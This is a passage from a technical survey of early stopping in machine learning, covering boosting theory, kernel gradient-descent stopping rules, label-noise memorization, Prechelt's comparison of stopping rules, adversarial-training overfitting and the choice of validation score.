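The error falls quickly to its minimum and then rises slowly. Bühlmann and Yu proved that this pattern is general when every eigenvalue lies between 0 and 1. The bias shrinks exponentially. Each round adds less variance than an ordinary extra parameter would, and the amount added eventually shrinks exponentially too. They offered this as a partial explanation of why boosting resists overfitting. But unlimited boosting still reproduces the training outcomes exactly, including their noise, and some finite number of rounds always does better.

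Extra boosting rounds help mainly when the learner is weak. Bühlmann and Yu showed that boosting improves on a single fit if the signal-to-noise ratio μ²/σ² exceeds 1/(1 − λ)² − 1 in every eigendirection of the learner with eigenvalue λ below 1. This threshold is 0.56 for λ = 0.2 and 99 for λ = 0.9. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some strong learners also gain. In one simulation with 100 points, a spline with 20 degrees of freedom was already so strong that further rounds increased the error. The error changed so slowly that a rule that stops when the change falls below one part in 10,000 would have run for 761 rounds. At that point the error was 1.09, still far below its limit of 2.

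For smoothing splines in one dimension, they also proved that a suitable number of rounds achieves the best error rate any method can guarantee. If the true curve has two derivatives, a cubic spline learner needs a number of rounds proportional to n^(4/5), where n is the number of examples, and its error falls as n^(−4/5). With three derivatives, the number of rounds is proportional to n^(4/7) and the error falls as n^(−6/7). The theorem shows that a good stopping point exists, but a user can't calculate it from the theorem without knowing how many derivatives the true curve has.

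Bühlmann and Yu chose the number of rounds by five-fold cross-validation, which holds out each fifth of the data in turn. On 330 ozone measurements from Los Angeles, this gave an error of 17.78, compared with 17.50 for the best number of rounds.

*Recursive Bias Estimation and L2 Boosting* (2008) treats each round as an estimate of the remaining bias and identifies smoothers for which boosting overestimates the bias and diverges. This can happen when λ is negative, because 1 − λ is then greater than 1 and its powers grow. In *Boosting for High-Dimensional Linear Models*, Bühlmann (2006) proved that L2Boost approaches the true regression function even when the number of predictors grows almost exponentially with the sample size. The result requires the true coefficients to be sparse, meaning that their absolute values have a small sum, and this condition cannot be verified from the data alone.

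### AdaBoost and the margin

The dispute about overfitting concerns classification, and above all AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in the 1990s. AdaBoost keeps a weight for every training example, equal at the start. In each round it fits a classifier g to the weighted data, computes its weighted error rate e, and adds αg to a running score F, where

α = ½ ln[(1 − e)/e]

AdaBoost then raises the weights of the misclassified examples and lowers the others. With a weighted error of e = 0.3, the weak learner's coefficient α is 0.42, and the weight of a misclassified example grows by a factor of 2.33 relative to the rest. The final prediction is the sign of F, the weighted sum of the weak learners.

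Practitioners noticed that boosting often kept reducing the error on new data after the training error had reached zero. In 1998 Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and Lee explained this by the margin. An example's margin is the weighted vote for the correct class minus the vote for the wrong one, as a share of all votes. An example that wins 60 percent of the vote has a margin of 0.2, and one that wins 90 percent has a margin of 0.8. Both count as correct, so further rounds can raise the margins without changing the training error.

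For any threshold θ above zero, a boosted classifier's error on new data is provably, with high probability, at most the share of training examples with margins below θ plus a term of order √(d/n)/θ, ignoring logarithmic factors. The VC dimension of the weak learners is d, and the number of training examples is n. The bound does not depend on the number of rounds, so further rounds do not worsen it if they keep enlarging the margins. It assumes that the examples are independent draws from one source. A user can compute the margins, but the bound is usually too loose to predict an actual error rate.

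### Consistency of stopped boosting

Statisticians instead saw AdaBoost as greedy minimization of the exponential loss, the average of exp(−yF(x)) with labels y of +1 or −1. Minimizing a loss without limit ought to overfit when the classes overlap. They aimed to prove consistency, meaning that the error approaches the lowest possible error as the sample grows.

Jiang proved that, under smoothness conditions on the data, AdaBoost produces a consistent classifier at some point in its run, but his proof does not identify that point. Zhang and Yu (2005), in *Boosting with early stopping*, gave a stopping schedule that limits the size of the steps and requires the total step length β to grow with the sample size n. This total must grow more slowly than √n for the logistic loss, and only about as fast as half the logarithm of n for the exponential loss. At 10,000 examples, √n is 100 and half the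 logarithm is 4.6.

Zhang and Yu also bounded the speed of convergence for the logistic loss. If the best available combination of weak learners has total weight B, then stopping at a total step size β of order √B · n^(1/4) leaves an excess loss of order √B · n^(−1/4). With n = 10,000, B = 4 and steps of 0.01, this suggests β = 20, or 2,000 rounds. The guarantee is weak, since the bound on the excess loss is at least 0.42, while a model that gives both classes equal probability has a loss of only 0.69. Zhang and Yu called the bound probably suboptimal. It also depends on B, which the user does not know and which may be infinite.

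*AdaBoost Is Consistent* (Bartlett and Traskin, 2007) proves that the original AdaBoost algorithm, with unrestricted steps, is consistent if it stops after n^(1−a) rounds, where n is the number of training examples and a is any number between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that combinations of the weak learners can approximate the best classifier. For 10,000 examples, a = 0.5 gives 100 rounds and a = 0.1 gives about 4,000. Both satisfy the theorem, so it does not determine which is better for a particular data set.

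None of these theorems implies that an unstopped run must fail. Jiang did prove this for data with a single predictor. In that setting, AdaBoost run forever agrees with the nearest-neighbor rule, which copies the label of the closest training example and is not consistent when the labels are noisy. He conjectured similar behavior in higher dimensions.

### Evidence that longer boosting can help

Mease and Wyner (2008), in *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting*, used simulated data, where they knew the lowest possible error, to test the advice to stop boosting early. In their most extreme test, 5,000 examples had 20 predictors unrelated to the labels, and 20 percent of the labels were in the minority class. The best rule always predicts the majority class and has an error of 0.200. AdaBoost, using trees with 256 end nodes, fitted every training label. After some early overfitting,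 its error on new data fell to 0.200 by round 1,000. In 99 of 100 repetitions, its error at that round was lower than the first tree's.

With five predictors and a real signal, AdaBoost's error after 1,000 rounds was 0.105, close to the minimum possible error of 0.1. A nearest-neighbor rule would have approached 0.18 on a large sample. Both classifiers reproduce the noisy training labels, but with AdaBoost those labels affect predictions only in tiny regions around the noisy points.

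With 200 examples and 10 percent noise, boosted stumps (trees with one split) soon overfitted, while trees with eight end nodes unexpectedly kept improving for all 1,000 rounds. The larger trees did better in 96 of 100 repetitions. Without noise, the stumps did better in 81 of 100. Mease and Wyner attributed the success of the larger trees to self-averaging, in which many dissimilar trees cancel one another's errors, but offered no theory.

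These experiments also show how hold-out stopping can go wrong. In the run with eight-node trees, the exponential loss on held-out data rose from the start, so a rule that monitored it would have stopped after one round, although the classification error was lowest near round 1,000. The classification depends only on the sign of F, while the implied probability, 1/(1 + e^(−2F)), depends on its size. A true probability of 0.9 corresponds to F = 1.1, but at F = 3 the model gives 0.998. Buja, Mease and Wyner (2007) likewise noted in *Comment* that probability estimates overfit quickly and severely even while classification continues to improve.

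In a response published with Mease and Wyner's paper, Kristin Bennett argued that optimization explained more of their results than they had suggested. AdaBoost converged so slowly with stumps that 1,000 rounds still amounted to early stopping, while with larger trees it converged early and later rounds changed little. She also traced the apparent overfitting of LogitBoost, a rival algorithm, to a numerical failure at about round 375. When she compared the two methods at the same high degree of convergence, neither showed signs of overfitting. But her measurements did not fully support the margin account. On data without noise, larger trees again produced larger margins, yet stumps classified new data as well or better.

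In another response, Buja and Stuetzle suggested that early rounds mainly remove bias and later rounds mainly remove variance, as averaging does in a random forest, but they acknowledged that no theory yet proved this. Bickel and Ritov (2008) took the opposite side in *Response to Mease and Wyner*, subtitled *And Yet It Overfits*.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different errors. For squared error, Bühlmann and Yu's theorem shows that stopping is necessary, because L2Boost fits all the noise if it runs indefinitely. A user who needs accurate probabilities also has good reason to limit the fit. For classification error, the simulations refute the claim that stopping is always necessary, but runs of 1,000 rounds on artificial data cannot show that AdaBoost never overfits. The safest course for a classifier is to monitor its held-out classification error and continue training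 well past the first rise.

### Stopping times for kernel gradient descent

A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of the similarities between a new input and the training inputs. This is a linear model in a possibly infinite set of features, so gradient descent fits it through the spectral filter. The filter's speeds are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, whose entries are K(xᵢ, xⱼ)/n. The kernel's function space is the set of functions it can build, together with a measure of their size called the norm.

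Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007), in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, used this to derive a stopping time. Write r for the smoothness of the true function relative to the kernel. With a constant step size, the error from unfinished fitting after t steps is at most of order t^(−r), and the error from having a finite sample is at most of order t/√n. The two balance when

t is of order n^(1/(2r+2))

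and the root-mean-square error is then at most of order n^(−r/(2r+2)). For r = 1 and 10,000 examples, t is of order 10 and the error of order 0.1, each multiplied by a constant that the theorem leaves open. The proof assumes bounded outcomes, which a user can often confirm, and a known r, which a user cannot.

These bounds hold for every bounded kernel, so they don't depend on how fast its eigenvalues fall. Taking that decay into account can improve the rate considerably. When the true function lies in the kernel's function space and nothing more is known, r is ½ and the bound on the mean squared error falls as n^(−1/3). For a kernel whose functions have one derivative, however, the best possible rate is n^(−2/3).

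### A stopping rule based on eigenvalues

Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, found a rule that reaches the faster rate and can be computed from the data. Let η be the sum of the step sizes so far, λᵢ the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix and σ the standard deviation of the noise. After rearrangement, their rule stops just before

(σ²/n) Σᵢ min(1, ηλᵢ) > 1/(4e²η)

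The sum on the left is roughly the number of directions that training has fitted, and is within a factor of two of the effective degrees of freedom. Multiplied by σ²/n, it estimates the variance. The right side represents the remaining bias, which shrinks as training continues. The rule therefore stops training when the variance exceeds the bias, and it requires no validation data.

Their simulations used 100 evenly spaced points, noise with σ = 1, steps of 0.25 and the kernel min(x, x′). The kernel's largest eigenvalues are about 0.41, 0.045 and 0.016, and all its eigenvalues sum to about 0.5. At step 10, η is 2.5 and the left side is 0.0124, below the 0.0135 on the right. At step 11 the left side exceeds the right, so the rule stops at 10. In their plot for this setting, the error reached its minimum by about step 20. With 10,000 points, the same calculation gives about 260 steps.

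Raskutti and colleagues proved that, up to the stopping time, the squared error is at most 4/(eη) with high probability, where η is the sum of the step sizes so far. After the stopping time, the expected error has a lower bound that grows with further training. For sufficiently regular kernels, the error at the stopping time shrinks at the best possible rate, which is n^(−2/3) for the first-order Sobolev kernel with n samples.

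In 10,000 simulated runs at each sample size, their rule had lower error than hold-out stopping when there were more than 50 examples. The hold-out method reserved half of its data for validation and stopped at the first rise in error.

The rule depends on assumptions that are hard to check. The user has to estimate σ and choose a kernel whose function space contains the true function. The bias bound also assumes that the true function has norm at most 1, which held in the simulations, where the norm was exactly 1. If the true norm is 10, the squared bias can be 100 times larger, and the rule may stop much too soon. Raskutti and colleagues noted that hold-out stopping might work better when the kernel is badly chosen.

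Constants also affect the stopping time. *Early Stopping for Nonparametric Testing* (2018) gives a version of the rule without the factor 4e², which runs for about 116 steps instead of 10 with 100 points and σ = 1. Theorems that leave constants unspecified can hold for both versions, although the error in the simulation began to rise long before step 116.

### Stopping at the noise level

The discrepancy principle, an older rule that goes back to the Russian mathematician Vladimir Morozov, uses the residuals instead of the eigenvalues. Training stops as soon as the residuals are as small as the noise. If the model equaled the true function, its residuals would be exactly the noise, so any closer fit can only come from fitting the noise.

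With 100 examples and σ = 1, the rule stops when the sum of squared residuals reaches about 100. For Gaussian noise, the sum of the squared noise terms has a standard deviation of about 14, so the threshold is only approximate in small samples. Training runs too long if σ is underestimated and stops too soon if it is overestimated.

*Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels* (Averyanov, 2020) proves that a rule of this type achieves the best possible rate for several kinds of kernel. The only assumption about the true function is that it belongs to the kernel's function space. On artificial data, the rule performed about as well as cross-validation.

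Stochastic gradient descent makes the discrepancy principle harder to analyze because choosing examples at random makes the residuals fluctuate, and the size of the fluctuations depends on the same residuals that determine when to stop. Jahn, Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer (2026) solved this problem for linear models with a constant step size in *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle*. Their rule stops when the root-mean-square residual falls to Cδ, where δ is a known bound on the root-mean-square noise and C is a safety factor.

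The factor C must exceed 1/(1 − q), where q grows with the step size and must be at most ¼. At the largest permitted step, C must therefore exceed 4/3. In the experiments, a factor only slightly above 1 could greatly delay stopping or prevent it within the time allowed.

Jahn and colleagues proved that the mean squared error of the stopped coefficients is at most a constant times

ρ^(2/(2r+1)) · δ^(4r/(2r+1))

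where r is the smoothness of the true coefficients and ρ is their size in the same measure. Under mild conditions on the spectrum and the step size, no method can guarantee a better rate against noise of this size. The expected number of steps is also within a constant factor of the ideal. The rule uses neither r nor ρ, so the user does not need to know them to run it. For r = 0.2, halving the noise cuts the bound by about a third.

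A user can compute the eigenvalues and the permitted step size from the data, but usually has to get the noise level from elsewhere, such as the known accuracy of a measuring instrument. The guarantee also requires that the true coefficients not be too smooth. For example, if the eigenvalues fall as 1/j², r must be below ¼, which no test on the data can establish.

Checking the residuals also adds computation, because updating them takes n operations per step once the kernel matrix has been calculated. Users with many examples can check once per epoch instead.

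### When stopping helps under label noise

The rules so far assume that training too long does harm. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, worked out when this is true for a family of kernels. Their data follow a model that Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) introduced. The inputs spread evenly in all directions, a share ε of the training labels is random, and the other labels follow a linear rule. The kernel is a function h(u), where u is the inner product of two inputs divided by their number of coordinates. The number of examples grows in proportion to the number of coordinates.

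In this limit the kernel splits into a linear part of strength μ₁² = h′(0), which learns the rule, and a remainder of strength μ⋆² = h(1) − h(0) − h′(0), which can fit individual labels. Gradient flow eventually fits every label, but stopping earlier gives a lower error exactly when

μ₁/μ⋆ > [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2)

The right side falls as ε grows, so noisier labels make early stopping useful for more kernels. The formula gives these thresholds for three simple kernels:

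| Kernel h(u) | μ₁/μ⋆ | Share of random labels above which stopping helps |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + u)² | 1.41 | any |
| exp(u) | 1.18 | 4.4% |
| exp(2u) | 0.68 | 30% |

On these inputs, the exponential kernels exp(u) and exp(2u) behave like Gaussian kernels, and exp(2u) is the narrower one. With 20 percent random labels, exp(u) gives its best model when training stops early, while exp(2u) gives its best model when it fits every label, including the random ones.

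The remainder of the kernel acts on the linear part like a built-in ridge penalty of μ⋆²/μ₁². The ideal penalty is the label variance that a linear function cannot explain divided by the variance it can. If the built-in penalty is at least this large, training never overfits the linear part, and the error falls until the end. Similarly, early stopping does not improve linear regression that already uses the ideal ridge penalty.

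At the boundary, the fully trained model has the lowest error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time. Above it, early stopping helps but cannot quite match the best ridge penalty. The gains can be small, and the phase diagram shows benefits of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points of test error for a kernel with a ratio of 0.73.

A user can calculate μ₁/μ⋆ from the formula for the kernel, but usually cannot tell what share of the labels is random or whether the rest follow one linear rule. The diagram shows only whether a better stopping time exists, so finding that time still requires validation data. The theory also assumes a fixed kernel, while a deep network changes its features as it trains. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová saw similar late improvement in large image classifiers, but left open how such networks might reach a favorable balance.

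## Experiments on when to stop training a neural network

The theorems in the previous section do not cover deep networks, so advice on when to stop training them is based mainly on experiments. Older experiments compared stopping rules on small networks. Later ones trained large networks on wrong labels or altered inputs, and tested which validation score to use for deciding when to stop.

### Prechelt's comparison of stopping rules

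In the 1990s most researchers picked a stopping rule ad hoc, or watched the error curve and ended training by hand. Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, compared 14 automatic rules from three families. Two quantities define them. The generalization loss GL is the percentage by which the current validation error exceeds the lowest one so far:

GL = 100 × (current validation error / lowest validation error so far − 1)

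The progress P measures how much the training error still moves over the last five epochs:

P = 1000 × (average training error / lowest training error − 1)

- GL rules stop once GL exceeds a threshold, so GL5 stops at a rise of more than 5 percent.
- PQ rules stop once GL/P exceeds a threshold. While the training error is still falling fast, later epochs have a better chance of undoing a rise in validation error, and dividing by P delays the stop.
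- UP rules compare the validation error with its value five epochs earlier. UP3 stops after three rises in a row.

All of these rules restore the weights with the lowest validation error. In the invented run in the first section, GL is 5.2 at epoch 4, so GL5 would stop there and keep the model from epoch 3, whose error was 0.58. A threshold of 6 would let the run continue to epoch 9 and restore the better model from epoch 6. If the average training error at epoch 4 were still 10 percent above its recent low, P would be 100 and the quotient only 0.05, far below the thresholds of 0.5 to 3 that Prechelt tried. UP rules compare each error with the one at the previous check, whereas patience compares it with the best so far. With a check after every epoch, UP2 would not stop the run within nine epochs, because the error never rises twice in succession.

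Prechelt trained fully connected networks with 2 to 32 hidden units on 12 real data sets of 214 to 7,200 examples. Half of each data set went to training, a quarter to validation and a quarter to testing, in three different splits. With 12 network shapes and three runs per combination, there were 1,296 runs. Prechelt applied all 14 stopping rules to every run, so lucky starting weights could not favor one rule over another. The table shows six of them, with training time and test error relative to GL2. The last column gives the share of runs in which the rule reached the lowest validation error that any of the 14 found.

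| Rule | Training time | Test error | Reached the lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP2 | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL2 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| UP4 | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| GL5 | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| UP6 | 2.38 | 0.990 | 74% |
| PQ3 | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |

The slowest rule took four times as long as the fastest and lowered the test error by about 4 percent. Much of the extra time was spent training past the best epoch, by an average of 28 percent for UP2 and more than 200 percent for PQ3. No family of rules had a large advantage, so Prechelt recommended a fast rule unless a gain of a few percent is worth several times the computation. The guide recommends a GL rule for someone who plans several runs and will keep the best one, because GL rules most often find a good solution for the time they take.

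GL rules did badly on the building problem. One of its three data splits was chronological, while every other split in the study was random. A validation set from a different period than the training set may give misleading signals, although one problem is not enough to establish this.

Prechelt expected similar results on tasks of similar size and difficulty, but called this speculation. Networks with millions of weights, trained on far more data with a learning rate that drops in steps, fall well outside that range. The runs also lasted at most 3,000 epochs, too short to detect the second, much later fall in test error that occurs in some larger networks.

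### Local overfitting and the choice of optimizer

Prechelt assumed that a network with too many weights overfits. Caruana, Lawrence and Giles questioned this in *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (2000). They took 21 points from the curve sin(x/3), added small random errors, and fitted polynomials and networks with one hidden layer. The polynomial of order 10 fitted well, but the one of order 20 swung widely between the points. A network with two hidden units and 7 weights also fitted well, as did one with 50 hidden units and 151 weights, about seven times the number of data points.

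Caruana and his co-authors trained these networks for 100,000 updates, until learning was complete, so early stopping cannot explain the result. They used backpropagation to compute the gradient of the error layer by layer and took ordinary gradient descent steps. The networks began with small weights, and gradient descent needs many updates to make weights large. A network needs large weights to express complicated functions, so training produces simple functions first. Similarly, the geometric bound in the first section limits how far a given number of steps can move the weights.

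A second experiment showed that overfitting can be local. The target curve was smooth on the left, where there were 5 points, and wavy on the right, where there were 15. A polynomial of order 6 fitted the left side but missed the waves on the right. A polynomial of order 10 fitted the waves better but overfitted the left side, and no order did well on both. Networks with up to 100 hidden units followed the waves without noticeably overfitting the smooth part. A single limit on capacity, such as the order of a polynomial, applies to the whole curve, whereas gradient descent used the networks' extra weights mostly on the wavy part.

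Caruana and his co-authors repeated the fit with conjugate gradient, a faster method that uses information about the curvature of the error. It reached a lower training error than backpropagation but overfitted, especially in the smooth region once the network was large enough to fit the waves. Even at its best network size, conjugate gradient was prone to overfitting. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to overfitting unless one also knows the optimizer, and a good number of steps for one optimizer may not suit another.

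They then used early stopping on seven harder problems, including pronouncing English words, steering a car from camera images and modeling a robot arm. The training sets had 100 to 1,000 examples and the networks had 2 to 800 hidden units. On four problems the largest networks did no worse than smaller ones. On the other three they did slightly worse, and it took many trials to confirm the difference statistically. Choosing a network that was a little too small hurt performance more than choosing one that was far too large.

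To find out why, they trained an 800-unit network on the pronunciation task and compared its predictions, after each pass through the data, with those of the best networks with 10 to 400 units. The large network's predictions were at first most similar to those of the 10-unit network, then the 25-unit network, then the 50-unit network, and so on. Stopping the large network at the right moment therefore gives roughly the model a smaller network would have learned. The comparison covers a single task, and they picked the best small networks by their error on test data, which a user could not do.

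On the pronunciation task, some small networks also became considerably worse with long training, so using a small network does not remove the need to watch the held-out error.

### Clean examples before wrong labels

None of these problems contained deliberately wrong labels, which a network can overfit. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced 20 to 80 percent of the training labels with random ones in one set of handwritten digits and one of small color images. In both sets, validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of its training data, then fell as the network fitted the random labels.

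They also measured how complicated the learned function was by counting the images whose predicted class changes after an alteration too small for a person to see. The count rose sharply as the networks moved from learning the real patterns to fitting the random labels. They then trained 100 networks for one epoch each from different random starts. With real data, the networks classified many examples correctly in nearly every run or incorrectly in nearly every run, which suggests that some examples fit patterns that networks learn early. With random data, the examples differed much less in how often they were classified correctly.

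Examples that share a pattern push the weights in the same direction, while each wrong label pushes them in its own direction. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) proved a theorem based on this intuition in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*. They assume that the inputs lie in K tight clusters and that all points in a cluster share one true class. The classes are numbers between −1 and 1 that differ by at least δ, and at most a fraction δ/8 of the labels in each cluster are wrong. The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function, and its hidden weights start at random values and are trained by gradient descent on the squared error.

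If the hidden layer is wide enough and the clusters are tight enough, with high probability the network learns to predict the true class for every point within the clusters, including training points with wrong labels. The number of steps this takes grows at most in proportion to K. The necessary width depends on the number of clusters and how distinct they are, but not on the number of examples.

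The proof uses the matrix of derivatives of each prediction with respect to each weight. For clustered data, this matrix has a few large directions and many small ones. The error on the true labels lies along the large directions, which gradient descent fits in a few steps. The wrong labels lie along the small directions, which take longer to fit. In the spectral filter for linear models, training time also separates fast directions from slow ones.

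A second theorem explains why fitting the wrong labels takes so long. Suppose two inputs lie within a distance ε₀ of each other and their labels differ by δ. For the network to output both labels, its weights must move from their starting values by a distance of order δ/ε₀, so a run that ends near its starting weights cannot fit both.

The theorem allows fewer wrong labels than real networks appear to tolerate. With two classes, at −1 and 1, δ is 2 and up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong. With ten evenly spaced classes, δ is 2/9 and the limit is under 3 percent. The paper's experiments trained a four-layer network with 4.8 million weights on handwritten digits, half of which had random labels. After 200 epochs, the network reproduced the corrupted labels almost perfectly and did badly on test images. When training stopped early, it gave nearly all the training digits their true classes.

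Corrupted examples were harder to separate from clean ones in color images. With 30 percent of the labels corrupted, the early-stopped network had clearly higher losses on most corrupted examples than on clean ones, but at 50 percent the losses of the two groups overlapped. Part of the reason may be that tight clusters describe digits better than photographs. The theorem also covers only one hidden layer and squared error, so it offers an explanation for the behavior of deeper networks but does not guarantee it.

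Random labels also exaggerate the contrast between learning true patterns and memorizing errors, because real labeling errors can be systematic. If several similar photographs of wolves are labeled "dog", a network can learn that error as early as a true pattern. Methods other than early stopping can also limit memorization. Arpit and his co-authors found that, of the methods they tested, dropout slowed the fitting of random labels the most without lowering accuracy on real data.

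### Validation data with wrong labels

A user whose training labels contain errors usually has validation labels with the same errors. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, asked whether such labels can still show when to stop. Suppose there are c classes and a share η of the labels changes to another class at random, with every wrong class equally likely. The error rate measured on the noisy labels is then

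noisy error = clean error × (1 − cη/(c − 1)) + η

When the factor in brackets is positive, the model with the lowest noisy error also has the lowest clean error. With ten classes, the factor is positive for η below 90 percent.

For example, with ten classes and η = 0.4, clean errors of 10 and 5 percent become noisy errors of 45.6 and 42.8 percent. The order of the two models is the same, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 2.8. With 1,000 validation examples, the standard deviation of each error estimate also rises from less than 1 point to about 1.6. Choosing the right epoch with noisy labels therefore requires a large enough validation set.

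The formula requires label mistakes to be spread evenly over all the wrong classes, and Toner and Storkey's theory does not guarantee that stopping on noisy accuracy works for other kinds of noise. In their experiments on standard image sets, stopping on noisy accuracy still came close to the best possible result with uneven noise, for six loss functions designed to resist wrong labels. But if most wolves were labelled "dog", a model would score higher on noisy accuracy by calling wolves dogs, and more data labelled this way would not correct the error.

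### Overfitting in adversarial training

A network can overfit badly even when every label is correct. Adversarial training slightly alters each training image to increase the network's error as much as possible, then trains the network on the altered image. The aim is a low robust error, which is the error on test images that an attacker has altered in the same way.

In 2020 Rice, Wong and Kolter followed this procedure on four image data sets. Robust test error was lowest soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose for much of the remaining training while robust training error kept falling. Long ordinary training on the same kinds of images usually does little or no harm. Stopping at the best checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, gave about as much robustness as nearly all the improvements to adversarial training published by then. Some of the progress in those papers may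 therefore have come from comparing a new method with an older one that had trained for too long.

Toner and Storkey point out that this success relied on a correctly labeled set for measuring generalization. Each check also requires running the attack on the held-out images, which takes much more computation than an ordinary check.

Later researchers tried to reduce the overfitting itself. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) perturbed the weights as well as the images during training, which narrowed the gap between robust accuracy on the training and test images. Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) found that data augmentation, or training on cropped or mixed versions of the images, raised robust accuracy when they combined it with averaging the weights over the run. Early stopping still serves as a baseline, because a new method needs to beat the old method's best checkpoint, not just its last.

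### Separating classes and giving accurate probabilities

The best stopping point depends on what the user wants from the model. Classifiers usually train on the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, study a known split of this loss into two parts:

log loss = calibration error + refinement error

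Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the true frequencies. A model is miscalibrated if, for example, it is right only 90 percent of the time when it states a probability of 99 percent. Refinement error measures how poorly the predictions separate the classes. Berta and his co-authors proved that refinement error equals the lowest loss that can be reached by adjusting the model's probabilities after training.

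Calibration error and refinement error often reach their lowest values at different epochs. Once a network separates its training classes well, it can lower the training loss further by becoming more confident. This makes it overconfident on new data, so calibration error rises even while refinement error is still falling.

An invented example with two classes shows the consequence:

| Epoch | Stated confidence | Share correct | Log loss | Log loss after adjustment |
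|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85% | 85% | 0.423 | 0.423 |
| 60 | 99% | 90% | 0.470 | 0.325 |

Stopping on the log loss would select the model at epoch 20. The model at epoch 60 separates the classes better, and lowering its confidence to 90 percent also gives it a lower log loss than the epoch 20 model.

The usual adjustment is temperature scaling. It multiplies the logarithms of the probabilities by a single number, chosen on the validation data, and rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to one. This never changes which class has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. Berta and his co-authors recommend fitting this number after every epoch, selecting the epoch with the lowest validation loss after scaling, and applying the scaling to the selected model.

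They tested the method with two image classifiers on three data sets. They trained each combination ten times for 300 epochs, using a tenth of the training data for validation. The table compares the method with stopping on the ordinary log loss. Both methods scale the final model, so the differences come only from the choice of epoch.

| Classifier and data | Test loss, usual stopping | Test loss, new method | Accuracy, usual | Accuracy, new |
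|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 0.120 | 0.119 | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.5% |

The loss fell by 2 to 4 percent on the CIFAR sets and hardly at all on the photographs of house numbers. On tables of mixed numerical and categorical data, the advantage appeared only with about 10,000 examples or more, a size that left 1,600 for validation. On smaller sets the results were too noisy to show which method was better.

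A calculation with a simple model supports the explanation. For two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier, refinement error depends only on the direction of the weight vector, while calibration error also depends on its length. Scaling after training corrects the length, so training only has to find the direction. Berta and his co-authors calculated that selecting on refinement error would lower the loss by 2 percent in one typical case and by up to 25 percent in others. Their calculation varies the strength of a ridge penalty instead of training time. Calibration error reaches its minimum first when most features are about equally informative, and refinement error does when useful features are rare.

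The same split probably explains why held-out loss and classification error gave opposite stopping times in Mease and Wyner's boosting simulation, where calibration error drove the rise in the loss.

### Which validation score to watch

*Don't stop me now*, a February 2026 study by Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, shows that how well validation accuracy serves a user who cares about accuracy depends on how the user applies it. The study compared two procedures. In the first, training runs to its full length, and validation accuracy is used only to select the best checkpoint afterward. In the second, it is also used to end training, after 20 epochs without improvement.

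They trained networks with one hidden layer on 26 tabular datasets for up to 20,000 epochs, with between 0.3 and 50 weights per training example. They also trained ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, on two image sets. The training loss was cross-entropy (log loss) or one of two alternatives, including the C-Loss, which has an upper limit, so a few confidently wrong predictions cannot dominate the average. For each run they computed the gap, the percentage by which the selected checkpoint's test score fell short of the best test score at any epoch.

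The table shows the 95th percentile of the gap for networks trained with cross-entropy, so only the worst 5% of runs had a larger gap. The macro-F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms in each class and weights all classes equally.

| Data and target score | Procedure | Watch cross-entropy | Watch C-Loss | Watch the target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, macro-F1 | full run | 31.2% | 21.8% | 17.1% |
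| Tables, macro-F1 | patience | 33.5% | 38.7% | 43.4% |
| Tables, accuracy | full run | 12.5% | 19.3% | 10.4% |
| Tables, accuracy | patience | 17.1% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| Images, accuracy | full run | 18.3% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Images, accuracy | patience | 18.3% | 1.6% | 3.0% |

With full training runs on tabular data, the target score was the best of the three guides, but it was the worst when it was also used to end training. A score that counts correct answers can stay the same for many epochs while the network's probabilities are still improving, and the patience rule treats a tie as no improvement. This probably explains many of the premature stops. The most extreme case was image classifiers trained with the C-Loss and monitored with macro-F1, where the gap was 3.7 percent with full runs and 97.2 percent with patience, so some runs must have ended before the network had learned much.

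For the image classifiers, monitoring cross-entropy worked poorly under both procedures. Overconfidence is a likely cause, since a few confident mistakes can raise cross-entropy steeply while accuracy keeps improving. Apicella and co-authors conclude that no single score works best everywhere. Their results suggest using a smoother score or a longer patience to decide when to end training and the target score to choose among the saved checkpoints, but they did not test this combination.

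The percentages overstate what a user loses because they are measured against the highest test score from any epoch of a run, and runs lasted up to 20,000 epochs on the tabular datasets. Part of that score is luck that no stopping rule could have found. The patience of 20 was also very short for runs of that length, and other values might change the ranking. The study included no language models or other transformers and did not vary the size of the validation set.

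### The price of validation data

Prechelt wrote that permanently keeping the validation examples out of training would waste data in a real application. The waste matters most when labels are few or poor. Prechelt also cites an analysis by Amari and colleagues, according to which early stopping brings no benefit when there are very many examples, so there is no reason to hold out data for it.

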